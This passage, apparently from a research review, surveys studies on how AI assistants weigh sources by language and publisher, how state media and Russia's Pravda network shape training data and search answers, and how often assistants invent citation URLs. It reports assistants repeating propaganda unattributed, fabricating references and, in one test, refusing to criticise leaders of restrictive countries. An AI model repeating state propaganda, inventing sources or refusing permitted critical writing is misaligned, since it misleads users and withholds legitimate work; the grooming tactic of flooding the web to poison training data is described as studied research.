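The models strongly preferred sources in English, Chinese, German and Turkish to sources in Russian. Between English and Chinese, they showed no clear preference in the short collections and probably a mild preference for Chinese in the long ones. Chinese and Western models behaved similarly, though the three Chinese models had a stronger tendency against Russian.

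Language may decide the answer more often than Östling and Kurfalı report. They say that other factors decide at least 90% of cases, because no model's choice followed the language more than 97 times out of a possible 1,200 for any pair of languages. But 1,200 appears to be the total for all ten pairs together, since their design gives each pair only 120 comparisons (24 matched sets of articles, each tested in five question languages). On that count, language decided about 81% of GPT-5-mini's choices between English and Russian (97 of 120), and the model chose English in 93 of those 97 cases. This was the most extreme result, and one of the other models, Command R7B, showed little overall preference for any language.

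The reader would seldom learn that the sources disagreed. GPT-5.2 never gave both names in its 2,400 answers on the short collections, and did so in only 13 of 2,400 on the long ones. The instructions discouraged longer answers by asking for only a name, but most conflicts still went unmentioned when the researchers removed that instruction. The researchers also set the models to reason as little as possible. Models that reason at length and look for contradictions do better, so a careful deep research agent might too.

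### Is it the language or the assumed reliability?

Östling and Kurfalı do not identify the cause of the result on Russian, but they argue against several simple explanations. The models could find the answer when all the articles were in Russian, so poor reading of Russian is not enough to explain it. An unfamiliar alphabet is an unlikely cause, because Chinese did well. The amount of training data does not fit the result either, because models often preferred Turkish to English.

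These experiments cannot fully separate the effect of language from the effect of assumed reliability. The Russian articles were machine translations of the English ones, so their content was no less reliable. But a model may have learned from its training data that Russian text is more often false, and applied that assumption even to a question about a band. A model wary of state propaganda might be expected to mark down Chinese as well, which counts against this explanation. A better test would attribute the same Russian sentence to BBC Russian in one run and to a state outlet in another. If assumed reliability were the cause, the penalty should be smaller for the BBC.

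In the citation experiment, the average gap was slightly smaller for Russian than for Chinese, so Russian does not appear to be a special case there. The penalty may therefore arise mainly when a model has to choose between conflicting claims, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

Models can judge the same text differently depending on its source's national origin. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political subjects. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four. Agreement fell most for DeepSeek's model, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations.

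In one example, DeepSeek's model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China. Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. An assistant that rated statements this way could undervalue the views of Chinese dissidents, which are often the hardest to find. The experiment did not include Russian speakers.

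### Preferences for named publishers and platforms

Researchers test for preferences between publishers in a similar way, by keeping an article the same and changing the publisher named on it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models this way. Its world news set has 20 outlets each from the United States, Europe and China, and none from Russia. The Chinese outlets range from Xinhua and People's Daily to the business magazine Caixin.

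The larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences ranked outlets in largely the same order. A model's answers to direct questions about outlets often poorly predicted which articles it chose. The study does not test whether the rankings of Chinese outlets match the outlets' reliability.

The American part of the study gives the clearest evidence that an outlet's name can outweigh an article's content. The models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and they chose right-leaning articles more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets had little effect.

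*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in real searches for products, hotels and academic papers. It compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 agents favoured some websites and avoided others.

They then looked at pairs where one item met one requirement fewer than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agents chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, they did so 2% of the time. Most of the effect of source information came from whether the agent could see the web address, which suggests that an agent could skip a Chinese government page because of its address, without opening it.

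The study also shows how training can create such a preference. The researchers invented pairs of shopping sites and trained three models to choose the better of two products. One site's name was on the better product in 80% of the training examples. After training, the models chose that site 70–75% of the time even when the two products were equally good, compared with about 50% before. A model trained on answers that mostly cite English-language outlets might learn a similar shortcut, though the researchers did not test this.

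The only Chinese platform in Song and colleagues' training tests was the shopping site AliExpress, and they did not study news outlets. Before training, when the products were equally good, models chose Amazon over AliExpress 55–60% of the time and over the American site Etsy 57–63% of the time. These similar rates give no sign that the models penalized AliExpress more than Etsy.

### When a preference is justified

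A model can improve its answers by favoring sources that have been more reliable. Suppose one outlet is right 90% of the time and another 60%, their errors are independent, and a question has two possible answers. When they disagree, the first outlet is right 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6)).

Some preferences follow an outlet's reputation. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave image-reading models screenshots of news articles and changed only the outlet's name. Their main test model's credibility scores correlated at 0.88 with outlet ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. But the model ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, contrary to those ratings, and a trusted name could make an article with warning signs seem credible. The test covered only eight British and American outlets, so the correlation is imprecise, and the test did not examine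 whether a model can tell Caixin from People's Daily.

Language is a much weaker guide to reliability than the publisher. A model that trusts all Russian text less will discount Meduza's reporting along with the Kremlin's. Once a model knows the publisher, the subject and the evidence, the language should make little difference to how much it trusts a claim, and any remaining preference for one language over another is probably a defect.

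Choosing sources by country has similar problems, and models may judge countries unevenly. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) found that five of six models favoured their home country when estimating press freedom.

The best argument for preferring sources in the query's language is convenience. *MLAIRE* (2026) cites studies of search engines in which users preferred results in the language of their query. In its own test, replacing an English passage with one of the same meaning in the query's language consistently made a model's answers more accurate. If the Sichuan notice and a complete English translation are both available, it is reasonable to cite the translation to an English-speaking analyst, but not an English summary that leaves out the payment clause.

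A source's reliability also depends on the claim. The provincial notice is the best source for the terms of the subsidy but a poor one for whether companies received the money, which truck operators would know better. Models can make this kind of distinction in some fields. In the study by Khan and colleagues, models chose papers labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the subject was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision. The effect was weaker for news outlets.

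A general preference for official sources would hurt the truck operators. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts from invented sources, all in English. Overall, the models favoured government bodies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. If an assistant with this preference found both the official notice and the complaints, it might report that the subsidies had been paid.

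Schuster and colleagues reversed models' preference for the more trusted source by repeating the less trusted source's claim. A model may therefore give extra weight to a claim it sees several times, even if all the copies come from one place. Where a government controls many outlets, their reprints could lead a model to give the official account extra weight, while censors remove the complaints that might have balanced it.

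## How state-controlled media shape the answers

A government that controls many outlets can influence an assistant through its training data and through live search results. Readers can more easily notice the influence of search results, because a link to Xinhua, China's state news agency, shows them whose account they are reading, while a sentence the model learned in training comes with no source. Search results are also quicker to correct. A search company can drop an outlet from its results in a day, but what a model has learned normally stays until the developer retrains it.

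Censorship strengthens both kinds of influence by removing competing accounts. Suppose the web holds 100 Chinese pages about the Sichuan subsidies, of which 60 repeat the official account and 40 contain complaints. If censors delete 30 of the complaints, the official share rises from 60% to 86% (60 / 70). To reach that share without deleting anything, the state would have to publish another 180 pages (240 / 280). The crawlers that collect training data and those that build search indexes both copy what is left.

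### What models learn from state media

The most thorough evidence on training comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. AI companies do not disclose their training data, so the researchers ran six studies that support one another, most of them about China.

Researchers searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models, for five-word sequences that also appear in state-coordinated news, meaning articles that the Chinese state scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The researchers' own summary, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, describes this material as 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up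 to 24% matched.

Commercial developers might have filtered state-coordinated news out of their training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorised it. They gave each model the first halves of distinctive phrases from this news and checked whether its replies contained the second halves. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text.

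To test how Chinese state media affect a model's answers, the researchers used them to further train Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. They chose Llama 2 because it had seen little or no Chinese state media, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. After training on only 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. If the training had made no difference, the figure should have been no more than about 50%. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the model trained on 64,000 documents said China is a democratic country.

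Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that training on state-scripted news made answers more pro-government than training on other Chinese text did, so exposure to Chinese alone does not explain the effect. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

The experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a commercial model. The researchers caution that recently added documents influence a model more, and a commercial model would have been trained on the same articles mixed with a vast amount of other text. Its developer would also have trained it afterwards on how to answer questions, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

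The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. In a blinded comparison, nine annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. Osmonbekov reports figures for individual models ranging from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap also appeared with questions real users had asked and with questions about Russia and North Korea.

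This comparison cannot separate the effect of state media from the effects of other differences between Chinese and English text. Writing by private bloggers who avoid criticising the government for fear of punishment could push a model's answers in the same direction. A model might also tailor its answer to what it predicts a Chinese-speaking user believes.

In the last study, researchers used 6,051 prompts to look for the same pattern in 37 countries. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that they chose countries home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language, and measured media freedom with the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, the models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Where it was freest, the answers in the two languages differed little, and the local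 ones were sometimes slightly less favourable. This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, but it makes an explanation specific to China less likely.

The models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers had retired most of them by the time it was published. The researchers therefore repeated the work on newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic and added DeepSeek and Grok. They report in Good Authority that the findings held. When they asked GPT-5.5 the country questions, this time for 38 countries, the local-language answers again favoured those in power more often where the media were less open.

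Media control aimed at a domestic audience would have been enough to shape AI answers, even without a plan to influence AI. The researchers have no evidence that governments had such a plan in the past, but they expect governments to try to influence AI deliberately in future, if they are not doing so already.

Models may also pick up restrictions on speech. Osmonbekov describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten commercial models were asked for material criticising political leaders. On average, they refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries, although the testers were in Australia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so developers can evidently avoid the problem. The test does not show whether the same models leave criticism out of their research, which is a different task from writing a protest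 flyer.

### How much training text comes from state media

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger count, with 118 million state media articles extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training datasets built from Common Crawl. State media supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages and 1.0% of the Russian ones, which seems at first to contradict the *Nature* study.

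Beijing directly supplies even less than these small shares. About a quarter of the state media pages in Chinese come from editorially independent outlets, a category that includes public broadcasters such as the BBC. The rest include pages from outlets that other governments control. China's own outlets have 419,000 pages in all languages except English, so they account for at most about 0.07% of the 636 million pages in Chinese.

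Both findings can be true because the researchers counted different things. Li and colleagues checked web addresses against a list of 1,183 addresses for state media in 173 countries, while Waight and colleagues matched wording. A commercial news portal's reprint of a *People's Daily* article would therefore count in Waight's *Nature* study but not in Li's newer one. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told Princeton SPIA that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general information environment.

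The list of addresses probably also misses many of China's provincial and city newspapers. But some of the matches in wording may come from independent articles that quote an official statement, so 1.64% could be too high as a measure of propaganda. The two teams also used different datasets, so their results can't be compared exactly.

For an analyst, the 24% in the *Nature* study is more useful than either overall share because it comes closer to the material a model would use to answer a question about a Chinese ministry. Most web pages have nothing to do with politics, and state media make up a larger part of the pages that do.

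Filtering training data with a list of banned websites removes state outlets' own pages but leaves reprints on other sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model for European languages whose developers used such a list and also filtered their Russian data by topic. A topic filter can catch reprints, but it could also remove independent Russian reporting on the same subjects.

State media supply a larger share of the pages in languages with little text online, with 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. The Uyghur figure does not show how much comes from Beijing, because the list counts US-funded Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur, as state-controlled. More than 40% of the Uyghur state media pages also have no label for the degree of control.

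In English, competing accounts from independent state media have nearly disappeared for a reason other than censorship. Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, while state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Multiplying these figures shows that controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only slightly, from about 0.14% to about 0.18%, while independent outlets' share fell from about 0.22% to about 0.01%.

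This change has been steepest since 2024, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out of crawling. A public broadcaster may have good reasons to block AI companies' crawlers, but doing so increases controlled outlets' share of the training data. The percentages depend on how the researchers classify outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, so Voice of America counts as controlled throughout. With 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

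### When an assistant retrieves state media

Li and colleagues also tested how reading state media before answering affects a model's answers. Four older models, including GPT-4o, had to choose which country each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, belongs to. The 720 questions were written in English and in the languages of the countries involved. The researchers varied the documents that each model could search and compared its choices with Wikipedia.

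Searching Wikipedia improved agreement with Wikipedia in seven of eight setups. Searching state media reduced it in eight of sixteen setups, made little difference in six and improved it in two. This comparison favours Wikipedia, which was both a source and the standard of truth, so the differences between languages are more informative.

The researchers compared a model's agreement with Wikipedia when users wrote in the language of the country that controls a territory and when they wrote in the other claimants' languages. The gap was widest when the model read only English-language state media from the country whose language the user was writing in. For two of the models, the relative difference exceeded 100%. This may be because governments write their English coverage to persuade foreigners, or because models adopt a position more readily from English text. The experiment could not distinguish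 between these explanations.

Searching in English does not keep an assistant from finding state media. In the part of the collection that Li and colleagues analysed, Russian state outlets had 215,984 English articles and Ukrainian state outlets had 4,066. Of the 1,476 topics in these articles, more than 1,100 appeared only in the Russian ones. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. Independent English-language media cover Crimea closely, so a search engine can return their pages too, but it may find few independent pages about a minor official or a village near the front.

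When the models could search all the claimants' state media together, their answers became more consistent across languages, but their agreement with Wikipedia was at its lowest. Mixing several governments' accounts may keep a model from adopting only one of them, but it does not show which account is right.

### False claims in Mandarin and English

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested 11 commercial chatbots on ten false pro-China claims and published the results in July 2026 in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026). For each claim, NewsGuard asked a neutral question about whether it was true and a leading question that assumed it was. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of their answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. These figures exclude a third type of prompt, which imitated a propagandist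 asking for help.

The sample is small. Each rate rests on 220 answers about the same ten claims, so the nine-point gap amounts to about 20 answers. Results for individual chatbots are even less reliable, with 20 answers per language. Meta AI had the largest relative gap, from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, or two false answers compared with five. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin. DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot in the test, had the highest overall rate of false answers at 40%, but Mistral's Vibe and You.com's assistant were close at 38%.

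Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources available in each language. In one example, they asked whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. In English, Vibe replied that there was no credible evidence of this. In Mandarin, it said the story was true and cited Xinhua. The Mandarin answers also cited Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while the English answers never cited it.

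The subject made more difference than the language.

| False claims about | Question in English | Question in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

The rate was higher for Taiwan than for the West, by 18 points in English and 13 in Mandarin. It was also higher in Mandarin than in English, by 10 points for the West and 5 for Taiwan. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little local news from Taiwan, so Chinese state media face little competition. But Taiwan has a free press that covers its politics in Chinese, so some of these failures probably occurred because the assistants did not find or use Taiwanese reporting.

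Stock phrases of Chinese propaganda, such as the assertion that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones. Pi, for example, responded with that phrase when asked in Mandarin to write a post about a false story involving Taiwan's foreign minister, but refused the same request in English. A stock phrase that does not address the request could well come from the model's training rather than its search results, but the audit did not separate the two.

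The news organisation NPR then worked with NewsGuard on a second test, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reached a much more encouraging conclusion.

| | NewsGuard's audit | NPR's test with NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 10, all pro-China | 15, from China, Iran and Russia |
| Languages | English and Mandarin | English |
| Chatbots | 11 | 6, the most used in the United States |
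| Answers | 220 per language | 180 |
| What counted against a chatbot | Repeating the false claim | Any answer short of a clear correction |
| Rate | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin | About 25% |

The English results are close, despite the different headlines. NPR's standard was stricter, because an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. The 25% includes answers that did only some of this, which NPR counted as muddled. NPR also left out You.com and Mistral, two of the weakest performers in the NewsGuard audit. Its test provides no evidence about the gap between Mandarin and English.

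NPR's main addition is a comparison with Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. In this comparison, a chatbot's answer failed only if it did not challenge the false claim at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the claim uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine could pass with one good link that the user might never open. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries corrected most of the false claims, while Bing's left most uncorrected. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context.

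Chatbots and search engines gave links to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at similar rates. Claude cited these sites more often when it failed to correct a claim than when it succeeded. This could mean that the sites misled it, or that some claims had few other sources.

Some answers included an appropriate warning, but only after repeating the false claim. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. An analyst who copied the opening into a briefing would have passed on the false claim and credited it to a respectable French source.

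### The Pravda network

The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, exposed the Russian network known as Pravda or Portal Kombat in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the network had more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get its claims into training data than to reach human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming.

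According to Lawfare, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on false claims from the network and found that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 study in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, challenged both the figure and the explanation. It criticised NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some answers as repetitions even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation.

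The study's alternative explanation is the data void, a subject that few reliable pages cover, so unreliable ones dominate the search results. If only Pravda sites mention a supposed laboratory in Armenia, an assistant that searches for it will find those sites, even if the network has not altered the model.

To test this, the researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 English prompts in April 2025. They ran each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 were responses to ten narrow prompts, five from NewsGuard and five that closely matched Pravda stories. The other three prompts, about false claims that reputable media had widely debunked, produced no Pravda citations. The researchers argue that successful grooming should have led to citations across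 all types of prompt.

Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support the claim. Of the other 30, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, and a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Copilot supplied almost all the Pravda citations, but Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers.

The study has its own weaknesses. Its 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, none of them in Russian or Ukrainian. Its central argument is also stronger against grooming through training than against deliberate flooding in general, because a network that wants to influence live search has good reason to concentrate on subjects that nobody else covers. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids, and the study itself accepts that people can create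 such voids artificially.

The Pravda network publishes on a huge scale, and chatbots sometimes cite it because little else is available on a narrow subject. It is still unclear whether its articles have also changed the models themselves through their training data. Researchers could test this by asking models about the network's claims with search switched off, and comparing the answers of models trained before and after the network began.

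### Why the Russian results differ

Later tests of Russian propaganda produced very different rates, largely because they asked different questions. Euronews (2026) reported that the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions; InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives the results. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated questions automatically from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, chose claims with little or no mainstream coverage.

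| Test | Questions | Models | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 prompts, 10 of them narrow | 4 | 416 | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos | 50 claims from one outlet | 5 | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with a Kremlin narrative |
| GDI | Claims from known data voids | 2 | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim |

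Greene and Shapiro have by far the broadest sample, so their figure is the best guide to how often an ordinary user would see Kremlin narratives in answers about Ukraine. The rate was under 10% even for questions built from propaganda, and lower for questions built from news. No model was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

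GDI's 70% figure covers a rarer situation, and it includes answers that handled the claim well. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 gave an answer an analyst could use, attributing the claim to Russia's defence ministry and adding that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral Large answered yes and gave no warning. When GDI put the question to Mistral eight times, the answers fell into four categories, ranging from saying there was no evidence to stating plainly that the village had fallen.

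A more useful measure is how often the models presented a claim as true. Mistral did so in 48% of the answers that repeated a claim, or about 34% of all its answers, and Claude in 28%, or about 20% of all its answers. These rates are still much higher than in the broader tests, as expected if data voids are the cause. Specialists are more exposed to the problem than most users because they ask about villages, minor officials and local agencies that few reliable outlets cover.

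Demos also found that while 52% of the answers rebutted the claim, 31% used the outlet's narrative without mentioning where it came from, giving readers no reason to suspect a Russian source. A count of false answers would miss this problem.

Counting citations of state media can also overstate bias. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank that advocates a hard line on US adversaries, reports that major AI platforms cited sources aligned with those adversaries in most answers about international conflicts. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). That may be a legal problem, but an analyst who asks for Moscow's position needs to read Russian state media, and an assistant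 that refused to cite them would omit relevant evidence.

Blocking known propaganda sites did not clearly make the answers more accurate. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 matched answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to mean much. The claims may have reached Claude through sites not on the list, just as reprints of state media get past filters on training data.

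Publishing reliable pages may do more to fill a void. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. Assistants can sometimes use a single correction in a language the user does not read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, described conspiracy theories for which the chatbot found the only rebuttal, in Turkish, and summarised it for him.

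## Fabricated and unsupported citations

A citation lets a reader check a claim only if the source exists, the link works and the page supports the claim. If an assistant reports that Sichuan has paid out its truck subsidies, the citation could have any of four faults.

| Fault | Example | What a link checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented work | A journal article about the payments that nobody wrote | Nothing, if the citation has no address or borrows a real one |
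| Invented address | A page that never existed on the provincial government's site | An address that does not open |
| Dead address | A payment notice that the government has since removed | An address that does not open |
| Unsupported claim | The original notice, which promises payments but does not report any | Nothing, because the page opens |

A link checker is a program that requests each cited address and records whether a page opens. It can't distinguish an invented address from a dead one without further evidence, because both produce the same errors. A citation can also have more than one fault. If the article is real and only the address is invented, the reader may still find the article by its title.

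### Invented and dead addresses

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to separate invented web addresses from dead ones. Their program requested each address and, if the server returned an error or the connection failed or timed out, looked for an archived copy from any date. It did not count "403 Forbidden" replies as failures, because sites often send them to automated visitors. A failed address with an archived copy was classed as a stale URL, meaning that it once worked and no longer does. One without a copy was classed as a hallucinated URL, which the researchers presume the model invented.

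The researchers applied this test to reports that AI systems had written for 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. The researchers report a total of 53,090 web addresses, but the ten systems they analysed account for only 23,269.

| System | Addresses | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
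| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Together, the two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of the URLs they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems that ran a single search. This difference reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research agents in general, because Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the two agents' URLs and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average single-search system. Gemini's agent cited 113 URLs per task, so a typical report from it would contain about 15 hallucinated URLs.

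Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend parts of web addresses it has seen into a new one that looks plausible. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited, but the researchers could not check how either system works.

The four GPT models in the table had no stale URLs. Websites lose pages, so a system that copies addresses from search results should cite a few dead ones. The researchers infer that these models made up every address that failed. But an extraction error could produce the same pattern. The program collected addresses by looking for text that began with "http". Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a loose rule could include the words after an address. The altered address would fail, have no archived copy and count as hallucinated.

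A second set of 168,021 addresses came from newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) answering English questions in 32 fields. Of these addresses, 8.2% failed to open, and the failure rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Most of the failures are probably dead pages or errors in the check rather than addresses the models invented, because the researchers took the addresses from the search tools' records instead of the text of the answers.

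Newer measured rates are much lower. *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios* found invalid references in 2 of 27 medical tasks for GPT-5.3 and 3 of 27 for DeepSeek-R1. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) tested four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, on 36 documents and found that stricter citation demands were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. An analyst who insists on a source for every sentence may therefore get more bad references. No comparable rate is available for the leading assistants of late 2026.

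### Why the archive test is weakest on closed systems

The archive test assumes a page never existed if it does not open and the Wayback Machine has no copy. This is a poor assumption for closed systems, because the logins, geo-blocking and fast deletion that stop a search engine's crawler can also stop an archive's. The test accounts for one kind of geo-blocking by not counting a "403 Forbidden" reply as a failure, but it does count time-outs, which are common when someone abroad requests a Chinese government site.

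In the hypothetical example below, an assistant cites 100 Chinese pages and 100 English ones. It makes up five addresses in each language, and 14 real pages in each language fail to open. The two sets differ only in how many of those 14 pages the archive has copied.

| | Chinese pages | English pages |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 5 | 5 |
| Real, removed, archived | 7 | 13 |
| Real, removed, not archived | 7 | 1 |
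| Measured as stale | 7 | 13 |
| Measured as hallucinated | 12 | 6 |

The true rate of invention is 5% in both languages, but the test gives 12% for Chinese and 6% for English. A researcher who trusted these figures would conclude that the assistant invents Chinese sources twice as often. In general:

measured rate = i + (1 − i) × u × (1 − a)

Here i is the share of citations the assistant invented, u is the share of real pages that fail to open, and a is the share of those pages that the archive has copied. The formula assumes that every invented address fails to open and has no archived copy. For the Chinese pages, i is 0.05, u is 14/95 and a is 0.5.

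Rao and colleagues nevertheless describe their rates as "conservative lower bounds". Their main evidence is an audit of 600 addresses from the second set that had given unclear replies, such as "403 Forbidden" or a failed connection. The researchers opened these addresses in a real browser and found that 89% belonged to working sites. This supports leaving such replies out of the count, but it doesn't show that the remaining failures are invented addresses.

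The audit also contains evidence against treating its estimate as a lower bound. The main test counts connection errors as failures, but 52% of the 65 sampled addresses with connection errors belonged to working sites. The researchers acknowledge that gaps in the archive make the hallucination rate too high, and they call their estimates approximate.

Other errors make the rate too low. Some sites return an ordinary page for any address, so an invented one seems to work. An invented address can also happen to lead to a real but unrelated page. On well-archived English sites, these errors could outweigh those that make the rate too high. On Chinese government sites and censored platforms, the archive's gaps probably matter more. The 3–13% estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

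The study gives no separate rates for the Chinese and English tasks, so it can't show how large the bias is. It also excludes the Chinese assistant Doubao, because the test classed all its addresses as hallucinated. The researchers took this as a sign that Doubao had not searched the web. But Doubao's records had no valid result for whether the addresses opened, so the test itself may have failed.

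A log of the agent's activity would be better evidence than an archive. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) treats a citation as fabricated if the agent never fetched the page. If an agent opened a Sichuan notice on Monday and the government deleted it on Tuesday, the log would still show that the page had existed. The log should also include search results, because an agent may cite a real page after reading only the snippet. Outside researchers seldom have such logs, but the companies that run the assistants could use them.

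### What automatic correction does

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a tool that an assistant can use to check its citations before it finishes an answer. The tool puts each address in one of four groups:

- live, if the page opens
- dead, if the server replies "404 Not Found" and the archive has a copy
- likely hallucinated, if the server replies "404 Not Found" and the archive has no copy
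- unknown, for every other reply, including time-outs and "403 Forbidden"

In the experiment, three models answered 435 English questions and could replace citations that failed the check. The share of broken citations fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano benefited less. It kept giving URLs that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final citations did not work.

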